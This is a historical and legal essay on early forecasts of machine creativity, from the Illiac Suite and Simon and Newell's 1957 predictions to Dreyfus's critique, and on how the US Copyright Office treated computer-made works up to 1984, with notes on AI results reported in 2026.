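# Early official forecasts of machine creativity, 1956–1997, and how they turned out

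## Authors, originality and the first computer-made works

In the mid-1950s computers at a few American universities and companies began to produce tunes, and within ten years other machines were drawing pictures. Over the next four decades copyright offices had to accept or refuse works that people had made with computers, and commissions and parliaments had to decide whether the law needed changing, all without knowing how far the technology would go. Computer scientists and law professors advised them. Some people expected machines to become artists, while others expected the computer to remain a tool, like the typewriter. By late 2026 much of the outcome is known. Generative models, which are AI systems trained on large numbers of existing works, now write, compose, draw and prove theorems.

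The officials treated machine creativity as a legal question. Copyright depends on an author, and a work made by a machine alone would not have one.

### What copyright protects

Copyright lets the owner of a work stop other people from copying it. The 1978 *Final Report* of the US National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which Congress created in 1974, is a convenient guide to the limits of copyright as American lawyers then understood them. According to the report, copyright covers an original work of authorship once somebody has fixed it in a lasting form, on paper or on tape. It protects the expression but not the ideas or methods. The report's main example was *Baker v. Selden*, a Supreme Court case about a book that described an accounting system. The copyright in the book was valid, but anybody could still use the system.

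The author is normally the person who created the expression, but authorship is also a legal status. American law treats an employer as the author of anything its employees write as part of their job, so a company can be an author.

Copyright requires a work to be original, which, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Toolkit*, means that the author created it independently and that it is sufficiently creative. The creativity requirement is easy to meet. A federal appeals court held in 1951 that an author need only add something more than a "merely trivial" variation, however poor the result as art. CONTU observed that the statement "2 + 2 = 4" does not qualify, whether it is written with a computer or a pencil.

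The US Copyright Office registers a copyright claim by examining and recording it. Registration is voluntary because copyright exists from the moment a work is created, as the Office's *Copyright in General* explains. But the owner of an American work must register it before suing anyone over it, and a court will accept a registration made within five years of publication as proof of the claim unless the other side can rebut it. An examiner may therefore have to take a position on computer authorship long before any judge does, and the Office was raising the problem by 1965.

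A missing author matters so much partly because other copyright rules depend on the author. Under the US Copyright Act of 1976, an individual's copyright lasted for the author's life plus fifty years, a term that cannot be calculated for a machine. Two people make a joint work only if they intend to merge their contributions, and the law does not treat a machine as having intentions. Ownership also begins with the author, so without one nobody can sell a licence or sue.

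American judges have since relied on these provisions. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the Copyright Office refused to register a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as sole author. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett cited the lifetime term and the intent behind joint works, among other provisions, according to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reported that the Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026. The human authorship requirement, the US rule that only a work with a human author can have copyright, therefore stands.

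The argument from the author's lifetime is not conclusive on its own, because the same Act of 1976 set a fixed term of seventy-five years for employees' work and for anonymous work, and a legislature could give machine output a fixed term too. The lifetime provisions are good evidence of what Congress had in mind, but they do not prove that copyright without an author is unworkable. Britain's Parliament took a different approach in 1988. Under section 9(3) of its Act, the author of a work that a computer makes without a human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation.

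### One tune, four possible authors

Suppose a program numbers the white notes on two octaves of a piano from 0 to 14, so that middle C is 7. It draws numbers at random and tests each one against four rules. The tune may not leap a seventh or a tritone, the harsh interval between F and B. It must begin and end on middle C and stay within one octave. In *Experimental Music*, Hiller and Isaacson (1959) described using these four rules for their first computer melodies.

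The user asks for five notes, and the tune starts on 7, middle C. The program draws 8, which is D, and keeps it. It draws 14, the C a seventh above that D, and discards it. It keeps its next draw, 10, an F, but discards 13, a B, which would make a tritone with the F. It then draws and keeps 9, an E, and 7, which completes the tune C–D–F–E–C. This raises the question of who wrote it.

The programmer chose the rules, and without them the output would be noise. But the programmer never picked the D or the F and may never hear the tune. *Baker v. Selden* is also a problem for the programmer's claim, since rules for making tunes look very like a method. With the first and last notes fixed, there are 3,375 ways to fill the three in the middle, and 1,074 of them satisfy all four rules. The programmer would be the author of all 1,074, including those no one has yet asked for.

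The supplier of the data has little to claim in this case, because the data was only a numbered list of notes. It would be different if the program worked from existing melodies. CONTU compared that situation to translation, in which the translator needs the novelist's permission but the novelist does not become the author of the translation.

That leaves the user, whom the commissioners thought the "obvious" author. But they also required some minimal human creative effort at the time of production, and asking for five notes hardly meets that requirement. A user who ran the program fifty times, kept one tune and changed its E to a G would have a better case. The result would then be a computer-assisted work, meaning that a human author used a computer as a tool. The current American test, given in the Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*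 (2025), is whether a human determined sufficient expressive elements.

The remaining possibility is that the tune has no human author. It is then a computer-generated work, and anyone in the United States may copy it. A user who wants to own it can still put their own name on the copyright application and not mention the program.

### The Illiac Suite

Programs of this sort existed before the law addressed them. At the University of Illinois, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the Illiac computer to simulate long chain molecules as random paths through space, with certain moves forbidden. They saw that a composer does something similar with pitch and time. In September 1955 they began work on computer-composed music, reusing part of the molecule code.

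The Illiac first produced random whole numbers, up to about a thousand a second. Each number stood for a note or, in some experiments, a rhythm, a loudness or a way of bowing. The machine then put every number through arithmetical tests that expressed rules of composition, and if a number failed, it drew another. After fifty failures it erased the piece so far and started again, which Hiller and Isaacson thought was close to what composers do when a passage is not working.

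The four movements of the resulting string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, follow the order of the experiments. The first moves from single melodies to four-part writing under a few rules of strict counterpoint, a traditional method of combining melodies. The second begins with random white notes and adds rules section by section until nearly the full textbook set applies. The third adds rhythm, dynamics and the black notes. For the last, the two men dropped the textbook rules and gave each melodic interval a weight, from thirteen for a repeated note down to one for a tritone, making the repeat thirteen times as likely. They then varied the weights and combined them with a second set that favoured small steps.

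In the foreword to the score of *Illiac Suite for String Quartet*, Hiller and Isaacson wrote that their only arranging was the overall form, the tempos and some octave shifts. In their book they reported more changes. They wrote the fourth movement's loudness marks by hand and thinned its texture from four voices to two in places. They also added a closing plucked chord to the first movement, for symmetry, and supplied the pitches for the opening of the third. All the output had to be transcribed by hand from Teletype symbols into musical notation. But they chose their material by unbiased sampling rather than picking the best passages, because they meant the suite as a "laboratory notebook" and not as a work of art.

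By the standards of the 1951 case, these contributions are probably enough to make the suite as a whole original, though hardly each phrase. Nobody had to decide the question. Players performed the first three movements in Urbana on August 9, 1956, and the score came out in 1957 with the two men's names in the composer's place and an ordinary copyright notice below. They did not think they were ceding any authorship to the machine. They wrote that a computer "cannot be expected to seek out new musical principles", and they did not consider the unpredictability it got from random numbers a form of creation.

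Also in 1956, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho programmed a Datatron computer to write popular songs. New Music USA's *Automation Divine* notes that of presumably thousands of drafts, only one, "Push-Button Bertha", ever appeared. This left much of the choosing to people, which the Illinois pair had tried to avoid. Computer-made pictures followed in the 1960s. In Right Click Save's *The Interview*, A. Michael Noll of Bell Telephone Laboratories recalled that a malfunctioning plotter, a machine that draws lines under computer control, gave him the idea in 1962 of deliberately combining random procedures with equations. Science Friday's *Booting Up Computer Art* describes how Frieder Nake made drawings in Germany in 1965 by feeding in instructions on punch cards and having a plotter move the pen.

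### Written rules and learned patterns

In *An Experiment in Musical Composition*, Brooks, Hopkins and colleagues (1957) at Harvard had a computer count which notes followed which in 37 hymn tunes. In their example, the notes C–E–G occur ten times in the tunes, followed by G five times, A twice, E twice and C once. After writing C–E–G, the program picks the next note at random in those proportions, so it writes G half the time. The team varied how much of the tune the program took into account, up to eight half-beats including the new one, and got more than 600 complete hymns from about 6,000 starts. With very little context, the tunes wandered and were hard to sing. With the most, a few were identical to hymns in the sample, and others joined the first half of one hymn to the second half of another. Intermediate amounts of context produced new tunes that still sounded like hymns.

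The main technical distinction in this subject is between rule-based and trained systems. In a rule-based system, a person writes down what counts as acceptable, and anyone can look up the rule that rejected a note. In a trained system, people supply examples and a procedure for extracting patterns, which are stored as numbers that no one wrote and that, in a large model, no one can easily read. Today's generative models train on millions of works, where the Harvard program used 37, and have billions of adjustable numbers instead of a table of counts. They can also combine patterns that never appeared near each other in the sample. Training also changes the claims of the four candidates for authorship. The programmer's share shrinks, the supplier of data has a grievance, and copying becomes a risk even when nobody intends it. Hiller and Isaacson considered feeding a machine statistics on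 Beethoven to obtain a "synthetic average Beethoven", but dismissed the idea as a tautology that could yield nothing beyond what went in. The Harvard results support their view for the longest context, where the program began to reproduce its sample, but not for the shorter ones.

### Three kinds of prediction

Forecasts about computer-made works often combined several kinds of prediction, illustrated here with invented examples. A capability prediction concerns what machines will be able to do: "By 1985 a computer will write a symphony that concertgoers take for a human composer's." A legal prediction concerns how well existing or proposed law will cover such works: "The present Act will settle who owns that symphony, with no amendment." An administrative prediction concerns an office's daily work: "Within ten years a tenth of the music that people send us for registration will be machine-made,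 and the forms will not mention it."

Predicting whether computers will produce creative works takes different evidence from predicting whether existing copyright law can handle them, so an official could easily be right about either one and wrong about the other. For example, a commission that saw no sign of a computer-composed symphony might still have been correct that the old Act would cope with one.

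The latest of these statements dates from 1997, and deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on very large collections of examples, took hold only around 2012. None of the forecasters had seen anything like a modern generative model, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing its details. It is fairer to judge them on whether they recognized that a machine could learn a style from examples and might copy them in the process, because the Harvard group had published both findings in September 1957.

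## What computer scientists predicted about machine art and proof

The best-known argument that machines cannot create dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In the notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people "know how to order it to perform".

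Ada Lovelace thought a machine might make music. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, she supposed that if someone could put the relations of harmony into a form the engine could handle, it might compose elaborate pieces of any length. Hiller and Isaacson later did something close to this with the Illiac. But she credited whatever the machine produced to the person who had ordered it. Lawyers later made a similar point with the tool analogy, which holds that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, adds nothing to authorship. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took up the question in a 1978 letter to CONTU.

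The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested that people's original work may also be only the growth of seeds their teachers planted. He also wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. He argued that anyone who thinks a machine cannot surprise its maker is assuming that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

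According to the University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation*, this changes the subject, since Lovelace wrote about originating something, not about surprising people. The five-note tune program supports that objection. Its 1,074 acceptable tunes would surprise anyone who had not listed them, but they all follow from four rules that a person chose.

Turing's better reply was that a machine might learn. He proposed starting with a program like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside. Lovelace's remark depends on people knowing how to order what the machine does. It does not fit a trained generative model, because nobody knows how to write down the instructions the model ends up following, although people still choose its examples and training procedure.

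### The forecast of 1957

Turing's forecast about machines passing for people in conversation was for some fifty years ahead. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made predictions for only the next ten years. Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Newell also worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and together they had written some of the first AI programs. On November 14, 1957, Simon delivered their joint address at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. It appeared early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

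Simon told the banquet that a computer would take the world chess title in the next ten years, provided the rules let it compete. A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". His fourth prediction, which did not concern authorship, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

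Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's evidence. One program proved theorems in logic, one played fair checkers, one designed small electric motors, and several knew the rudiments of chess. He warned that successful examples were "still very few". His musical example was the Illiac, which he believed used Palestrina's counterpoint, and he cited "a competent judge" who found the result "aesthetically interesting". The forecast about critics therefore rested on one second-hand opinion of a suite that its makers regarded as a laboratory notebook.

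The deadline was November 1967. The chess prediction is easy to score because anyone can check who the champion is. Scoring the other two depends on what counts as an important theorem and on which critics one asks.

### Chess

The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, according to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) was the first detailed critique of the field. Dreyfus found no program that could play even amateur chess. One chess expert, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read the articles behind the forecast and "laughed, because I knew too much about chess". When the forecast's ten years ended, the strongest program was MIT's Mac Hack, which beat Dreyfus and could beat weak club players.

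In May 1997, twenty-nine and a half years after Simon and Newell's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list that October, pointed out that the match was not for the official title. No computer has ever held that title because the championship is for people, a restriction Simon and Newell had allowed for in their wording.

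Simon and Newell expected a winning chess program to play as a person does, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick out a few promising moves and ignore the rest. Deep Blue instead examined some 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips and scored them with a formula that its programmers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Simon and Newell were right that a machine would beat the world champion, but they had based their ten-year forecast on progress with a different method.

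### Theorems

Newell and Simon's own theorem prover, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic from the 1910s. People had already proved all 52. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

Dreyfus collected some of the exaggerated claims that followed. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had found a proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. That forecast had plainly failed by 1965.

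The first good candidate came in October 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins, a mathematician at Harvard, had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations state that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

This holds in every Boolean algebra. The expression not(x or y) means "neither x nor y", and not(x or not y) means "y but not x". Together they cover exactly the cases in which x is false, so negating their combination gives x. The hard question was whether anything that obeys the three equations must be a Boolean algebra.

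William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found that the answer was yes after a search of about eight days. It repeatedly combined equations to derive new ones until it reached one that the mathematician Steve Winker had already shown would be enough for a proof. Argonne's press release, which Sullivan quoted, emphasised that some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on the problem. Sullivan observed that the program had proved the theorem but had not discovered it, since people had posed the question. Little other mathematics depended on the answer. A machine did prove a new theorem, twenty-nine years late, but calling the theorem "important" is generous.

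On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which was posed in 1991. The conjecture holds that although a wave can focus very sharply, the worst focusing is brief, so there is far less of it at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation, and the proof also settles the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures, two central problems of analysis. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that the model produced its argument on October 18, and that a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, was ready the next day.

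Another result in the same announcement bears more directly on Lovelace's claim. Most computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve a basic logic problem, and hundreds of papers assumed it. OpenAI's model proved it false, which people had not known how to order a machine to do.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because it was a collaboration, the proof matches the forecast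 less closely than the October results do. On December 4 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). The counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure.

Simon and Newell wrote "discover and prove", but the famous results of 2026 settle questions that people had already asked. Some less famous results come closer to the strict wording. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the hundreds of results that the company released in early October, includes a way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. People had long looked for faster methods, but that figure came from the machine's work. Not every paper in the collection has a computer-checked proof.

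On a strict reading, then, the theorem prediction came true in 2026, nearly fifty-nine years late. By then experts had become too cautious. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year.

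Simon and Newell hoped to learn from their programs how people think, so they would probably have been puzzled by how hard the 2026 proofs are to read. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

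### Pictures, prose and music

By November 1967, no computer had written music that critics generally admired. Computers came closer with pictures. In 1966 A. Michael Noll showed 100 people a copy of Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* beside a picture that his computer had made by scattering short bars partly at random. Only 28 correctly identified the computer's picture, and 59 preferred it. But an arrangement of short black bars is about as easy to imitate as any painter's work, so the result shows little about harder styles.

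The British painter Harold Cohen spent about four decades on a more ambitious program, AARON, which he began in California in the early 1970s. He wrote its rules himself rather than training it on existing pictures. The rules covered how to close a shape, how to keep one figure from running into another and, from the 1980s, how human bodies and plants fit together. The program drew with a pen and did not repeat itself, and the Tate Gallery in London exhibited its work in 1983. For years Cohen coloured drawings by hand because he had not found rules for colour. He also chose what to exhibit. AARON could draw all night without him, but its style changed only when he rewrote the program. AARON is good evidence that written rules could produce work fit for a museum when an accomplished painter spent decades writing them.

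*The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of prose and poems from 1984, is much weaker evidence. The publisher billed it as the first book ever written by a computer, and William Chamberlain wrote in the introduction that people had corrected only the spelling. Chamberlain and the programmer Thomas Etter had created the program, RACTER, which picked words at random from sorted lists, fitted them into sentence patterns and reused some of them later to give an impression of continuity. In 1993 the writer Jorn Barger examined the version on sale to the public and concluded that a person must have written elaborate templates for the book in advance. Chamberlain also chose which output to print. An official who believed the publisher's claim in 1984 would have badly overestimated what machines could do with language.

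The best case in music was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, which the composer David Cope began in 1981. Cope entered works by a single composer, and the program cut them into short fragments, often a beat long, and recorded which notes each fragment led to. To compose, it chained fragments from different works so that each began on the notes the previous one had led to. It also kept intact some short patterns that recurred across several works, because Cope considered these "signatures" essential to a style. The method had much in common with that of the Harvard hymn program of 1957, but EMI handled several voices at once and followed a plan for the whole piece.

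In October 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one by EMI in Bach's style and one by her husband, the music theorist Steve Larson. George Johnson reported in the *New York Times* that the audience took EMI's piece for the Bach and Larson's for the computer's. This probably doesn't fulfill the prediction about music, because the listeners were not a panel of critics, the music imitated a composer whom critics already admired, and Cope had chosen which of the program's many pieces the public heard. If it does, all three predictions came true between October 1996 and October 1997, each about thirty years late.

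Trained systems have since made this kind of imitation routine. According to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), the Bach chorales of DeepBach, a 2017 system, were already difficult to distinguish from originals. In the summer of 2025 Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), asked listeners to identify the AI song in pairs of whole songs. One song in each pair was generated by a user of the service Suno, and the other was by an independent human artist. The researchers kept the 308 listeners who recognised Beethoven's Fifth in a trap question and knew none of the other songs. Each judged four pairs. When the pairs were random, listeners who named one song as the AI's were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, perhaps because small faults in the voices were then easier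 to notice.

Those percentages leave out the 43% of all answers in which the listener wrongly said that both songs were AI-made, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell. Listeners identified the right song in only about a third of all answers. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

A November 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos produced a more famous figure, that AI music fools 97% of listeners. Participants heard three tracks, two of them made by AI, and counted as fooled unless they identified all three correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so the listeners' 3% success rate is worse than guessing and reflects the scoring as much as the music.

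Simon and Newell's forecast was about whether people would think a machine's work was good, which is a separate question from whether they could tell that a machine made it. Figueiredo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which participants generally preferred AI songs to those of independent artists. For poetry, Porter and Machery (2024) found that 1,634 ordinary readers could tell AI poems from those of well-known poets only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Readers also rated the AI poems higher, unless the researchers told them that a machine had written them.

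The closest thing to a test with critics is a study of prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had leading models and writers from graduate writing programmes imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models worked from prompts alone, but they preferred the models' writing after the models were further trained on an author's complete works. The prediction about music has come true with the public, but it is hard to say whether it has with critics.

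### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus wrote his paper for RAND, where Newell worked, and according to Brey (2001) RAND released it over Newell and Simon's objections. Much of it documents a pattern of quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In machine translation, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million in the ten years since the first mechanical dictionary without getting a good translator. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had attributed this to researchers quickly solving many problems, but only the simplest ones, and mistaking the "few" that remained for loose ends, a flaw the 1957 forecast shares.

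Dreyfus argued that people handle information in ways that no one could program. A good chess player senses that one part of the board matters before counting out any moves, and he called this fringe consciousness. People also separate what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they understand an ambiguous remark from its context without listing the possible readings. A programmer would have to supply a rule for picking out the relevant facts, then a rule for when to apply that rule, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that chess and ordinary language would require computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the brain.

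Dreyfus made enemies. A draft reply by Seymour Papert of MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter headed "Liars?", on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties. A reader's comment on *AI prediction case study 2* makes a less angry criticism, that Dreyfus always predicted failure and so we can learn nothing from him, just as we could learn nothing from a weather forecaster who always predicted sun. This is unfair, since Dreyfus sorted tasks into those that programmers could manage and those they could not, and he counted simple games and mechanical proofs as possible.

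Dreyfus was right about chess for thirty-two years, until a machine won by searching, without anything like fringe consciousness. He was right about language for longer. Nobody ever wrote a set of rules that could translate well or hold a conversation, and the systems that now do both learned from examples. They run on ordinary digital chips, so no new sort of computer was necessary. A defender could answer that neural networks were inspired by the brain and that Dreyfus's real target was written rules, but he treated the limits of written rules as the limits of digital computers, fifteen years after Turing described a machine that would learn.

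## The US Copyright Office and authorship by computer, 1956–1984

By the mid-1960s, a few people had applied to the US Copyright Office to register works they had made with computers. Its examiners had to answer every application, even though no one yet knew whether Simon or Dreyfus was right about machines. Accounts of the period repeatedly mention the 1956 song "Push-Button Bertha" and a drawing that A. Michael Noll made at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1963. The evidence about the drawing is much better.

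### A song and a drawing

"Push-Button Bertha" premiered in July 1956 on a Los Angeles television programme about science. Martin Klein, one of the two programmers, was also the host. According to New Music USA, he and Douglas Bolitho studied the year's hundred most popular songs and found three regularities. For example, a song had between 35 and 60 notes, and after five rising notes the next one fell. They added three older rules of melody and then, as at Illinois, had the computer test random numbers against the rules. Klein wrote that they had set out to produce popular music as poor as the human kind, only faster. Jack Owens, a professional composer, wrote the lyrics, a love song to the computer.

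Accounts closer to the event do not support the claim, often repeated by legal writers, that the Office refused to register the song because nobody had ever registered music written by a machine. New Music USA's history, which draws on Klein's June 1957 article about the program, does not mention a copyright application. Neither does Datatron 205 and 220 Blog's *Bertha Preserves the Datatron* (2009). Klein knew how to copyright a song, since he had done it as a teenager for a piano and accordion number called "Squeeze-Box Stomp".

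In 1965 the Office's staff recalled that "in past years" they had received an application for a musical composition created by computer, but they did not give its title, its date or their decision. It may have been "Push-Button Bertha", but it could as easily have been the *Illiac Suite*, whose score carried a copyright notice in 1957. The story that the Office refused to register "Push-Button Bertha" is therefore unconfirmed. Refusing the whole song would also have been hard to justify, because a human, Owens, wrote the words, whatever the status of the tune.

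Noll's own account of the picture, dated November 2025, appears in *Gaussian-Quadratic*, a catalogue entry from ZKM, a museum in Karlsruhe. His program calculated a series of points, taking each point's horizontal position from random numbers that followed a bell curve and its vertical position from a quadratic equation. The plotter could not go higher than 1,023, so larger values wrapped round to the bottom of the picture (1,100 became 76), and the points began to climb again. Noll had not planned this, but the result reminded him of a Cubist painting by Picasso. Of the many versions, he particularly liked one from 1963. His managers did not want him to call such things art, so he called them patterns.

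The Howard Wise Gallery showed the picture in April 1965, and afterwards a Bell Laboratories lawyer suggested that Noll try to register it. Noll's letter to the Office mentioned that it was computer art, and the Office replied that it could register only works by humans. Noll answered that a program combining mathematics with randomness had created the picture, and the Office replied that it could not register randomness. He then explained that a program had also calculated the random numbers, so they only appeared random to people. The Office then registered the work, which Noll thinks was perhaps the first piece of digital computer art it had registered.

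This account is one man's recollection sixty years later, without the Office's letters. *Randomness, order, art and copyright* quotes an earlier account by Noll that has the same two refusals in the same order. It adds that, after the first refusal, he pointed out that a human being wrote the program.

Noll finally persuaded the examiner by arguing that a formula fixed every number. This was a strange argument for a copyright claim, because it meant that anyone who ran the program from the same starting point would get the same picture, which makes the picture look more like a calculation than a work of authorship. Noll had better arguments, since he had chosen the equation and picked one version because he liked it. Perhaps the examiner was worried that nothing had determined the picture, and was reassured to hear that a formula had.

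### "Authorship by computer"

The Office's Examining Division, which checked applications before registration, dealt with such letters. Barbara Ringer, who later became head of the whole Office, ran the Division. The *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965), which covers the year to June 30, 1965, has two paragraphs on the subject under the heading "Authorship by computer".

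Those paragraphs contain little evidence. Besides the musical composition from past years, applicants had that year claimed copyright in an abstract drawing and various compilations, all of them the "work" (the Division's quotation marks) of computers. The drawing could have been Noll's, since he applied after a show in April and his application could have arrived before the end of June, but the Division named no artist and Noll did not mention the report.

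From these few cases the Division predicted what computers would produce and how that would affect registration. It thought it "not unreasonable to expect" more works that computers had "proximately produced". "Proximately" is a legal term for immediate causation, so it leaves room for a person further back in the chain. The Division then predicted that many applications would not reflect the true nature of the authorship, and that examiners would register works they would have refused if they had known the facts.

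The staff had good reason to expect this. The Division handled more than 316,000 applications that year, registered almost 294,000 works and sent nearly 43,000 pieces of correspondence with 63 budgeted posts, three fewer than the year before. This was about 5,000 applications a year for each post, or some twenty every working day, and examiners' loads were higher because the posts included secretaries and clerks. Registrations had grown by 30.5% since 1956, while posts had grown by 8.5%. The Division estimated that each examiner was doing the equivalent of an extra day's work a week. An examiner with that workload could look at the form and the copy that came with it, but a page of sheet music looks much the same whether a person or a computer composed it.

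According to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), the Office announced in May 1964, after long consideration, that it would accept computer programs, but it had already registered one in February 1963. The registration number began with A, the class for books, so an examiner had presumably taken the program for an ordinary technical book, even though its title included the words "Code for the IBM-7090".

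In its announcement about programs, the Office followed its policy of settling doubtful questions in the applicant's favour. Its lawyers were unsure whether a program was an author's writing or whether a reel of tape counted as a copy. Only sixteen programs arrived in fiscal 1965. One came on magnetic tape, and because a full printout would have stood twelve feet high, the Office accepted pages from the beginning, middle and end. The Division noted that an industry always takes some time to discover a new form of protection, and it probably expected computer-made works to increase just as gradually.

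The Division would not refuse works merely because a computer "may have been used in some manner" in creating them. It pointed out that a typewriter is also a machine, and that nobody thinks authors lose copyright by typing their manuscripts. The Division made only limited use of this early tool analogy, to show that the use of a machine does not by itself determine whether a work has a human author. It left open whether a computer could be more than a tool. The "crucial question", it said in the next sentence, was whether a human was the author and the computer merely the instrument, or whether the work was "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

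The Copyright Office's decision not to reject every work made with a computer has held up very well. By 2026 people use a computer at some stage in making almost every book, song and picture, so a blanket ban would leave the Office little to register.

### Two versions of the question

The Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, revised the question in his annual report for 1965, and CONTU quoted his version in 1978. The Division had asked who conceived and executed "the creation", as though each work had a single answer. Kaminstein asked about the traditional elements of authorship in the work, which he listed as literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement.

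The list probably owes something to compilations such as directories and indexes, which earn copyright through the selection or arrangement of their entries. People were already using computers to sort such entries. The list had a more important effect on mixed works, such as a book with a story written by a person and pictures made by a machine. Under the Division's question, an examiner would have to accept or refuse the whole book, while Kaminstein's would let the examiner accept the words and refuse the pictures. His wording is slightly inconsistent, since he also asks whether the work is "basically" a human's, which sounds like one verdict on the whole. But the Office later used his idea of examining a work element by element.

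Neither version covers a person who conceives a work only in general terms and leaves the rest to the machine. Under the question's wording, a work falls outside copyright only if the machine both "conceived" and "executed" it. Noll conceived the equation and the computer executed it, so he is fairly clearly the author. It is less clear who conceived the sudden drops from the top of the picture to the bottom, because they came from the plotter's limits and Noll only noticed and kept them.

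### The rule in the manuals

For several years the U.S. Copyright Office gave its examiners no written rule on human authorship. In the 1967 edition of its staff manual, the *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices*, asterisks in the table of contents show that the general part on what could be copyrighted and the part on works of art had not yet been written. The 1973 edition required a work to owe its origin to a "human agent". The appeals court cited this rule when it ruled on Stephen Thaler's picture, in a decision reprinted in Picker's *Copyright* (2025).

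The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* (1984) covered authorship in much more detail. It stated that the term "authorship" implies that a work must owe its origin to a human being, and it excluded material produced by nature, plants or animals alone. For pictures and sculpture, it also ruled out anything that a mechanical process or random selection had produced "without any contribution by a human author". Its examples included a piece of driftwood, even if somebody had polished and mounted it; a linoleum floor covering with a pebble design laid down by a mechanical process in unrepeatable random patterns; and a plastic novelty with coloured liquid sealed inside, which formed a new shape whenever anyone pressed it.

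The linoleum example fits the letters to Noll quite well, because his last argument amounted to showing that a program could repeat his pattern. It also shows what the U.S. Copyright Office meant by a contribution. Somebody had designed the linoleum process and presumably chosen the colours of the pebbles, and if that were enough, the floor covering would have had a human author. So the contribution has to be to the particular pattern, not just to the process that makes patterns. On that reading, the programmer of a tune-writing machine has no claim to the tunes.

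Neither exclusion mentions computers, which appear instead in the chapter on music. There the U.S. Copyright Office listed works "whose production involves the use of a computer" among those it could register. These passages omit the 1965 question about man or machine, which returned in a later edition. By 1984 the examiners' written examples of works without authors were linoleum and driftwood.

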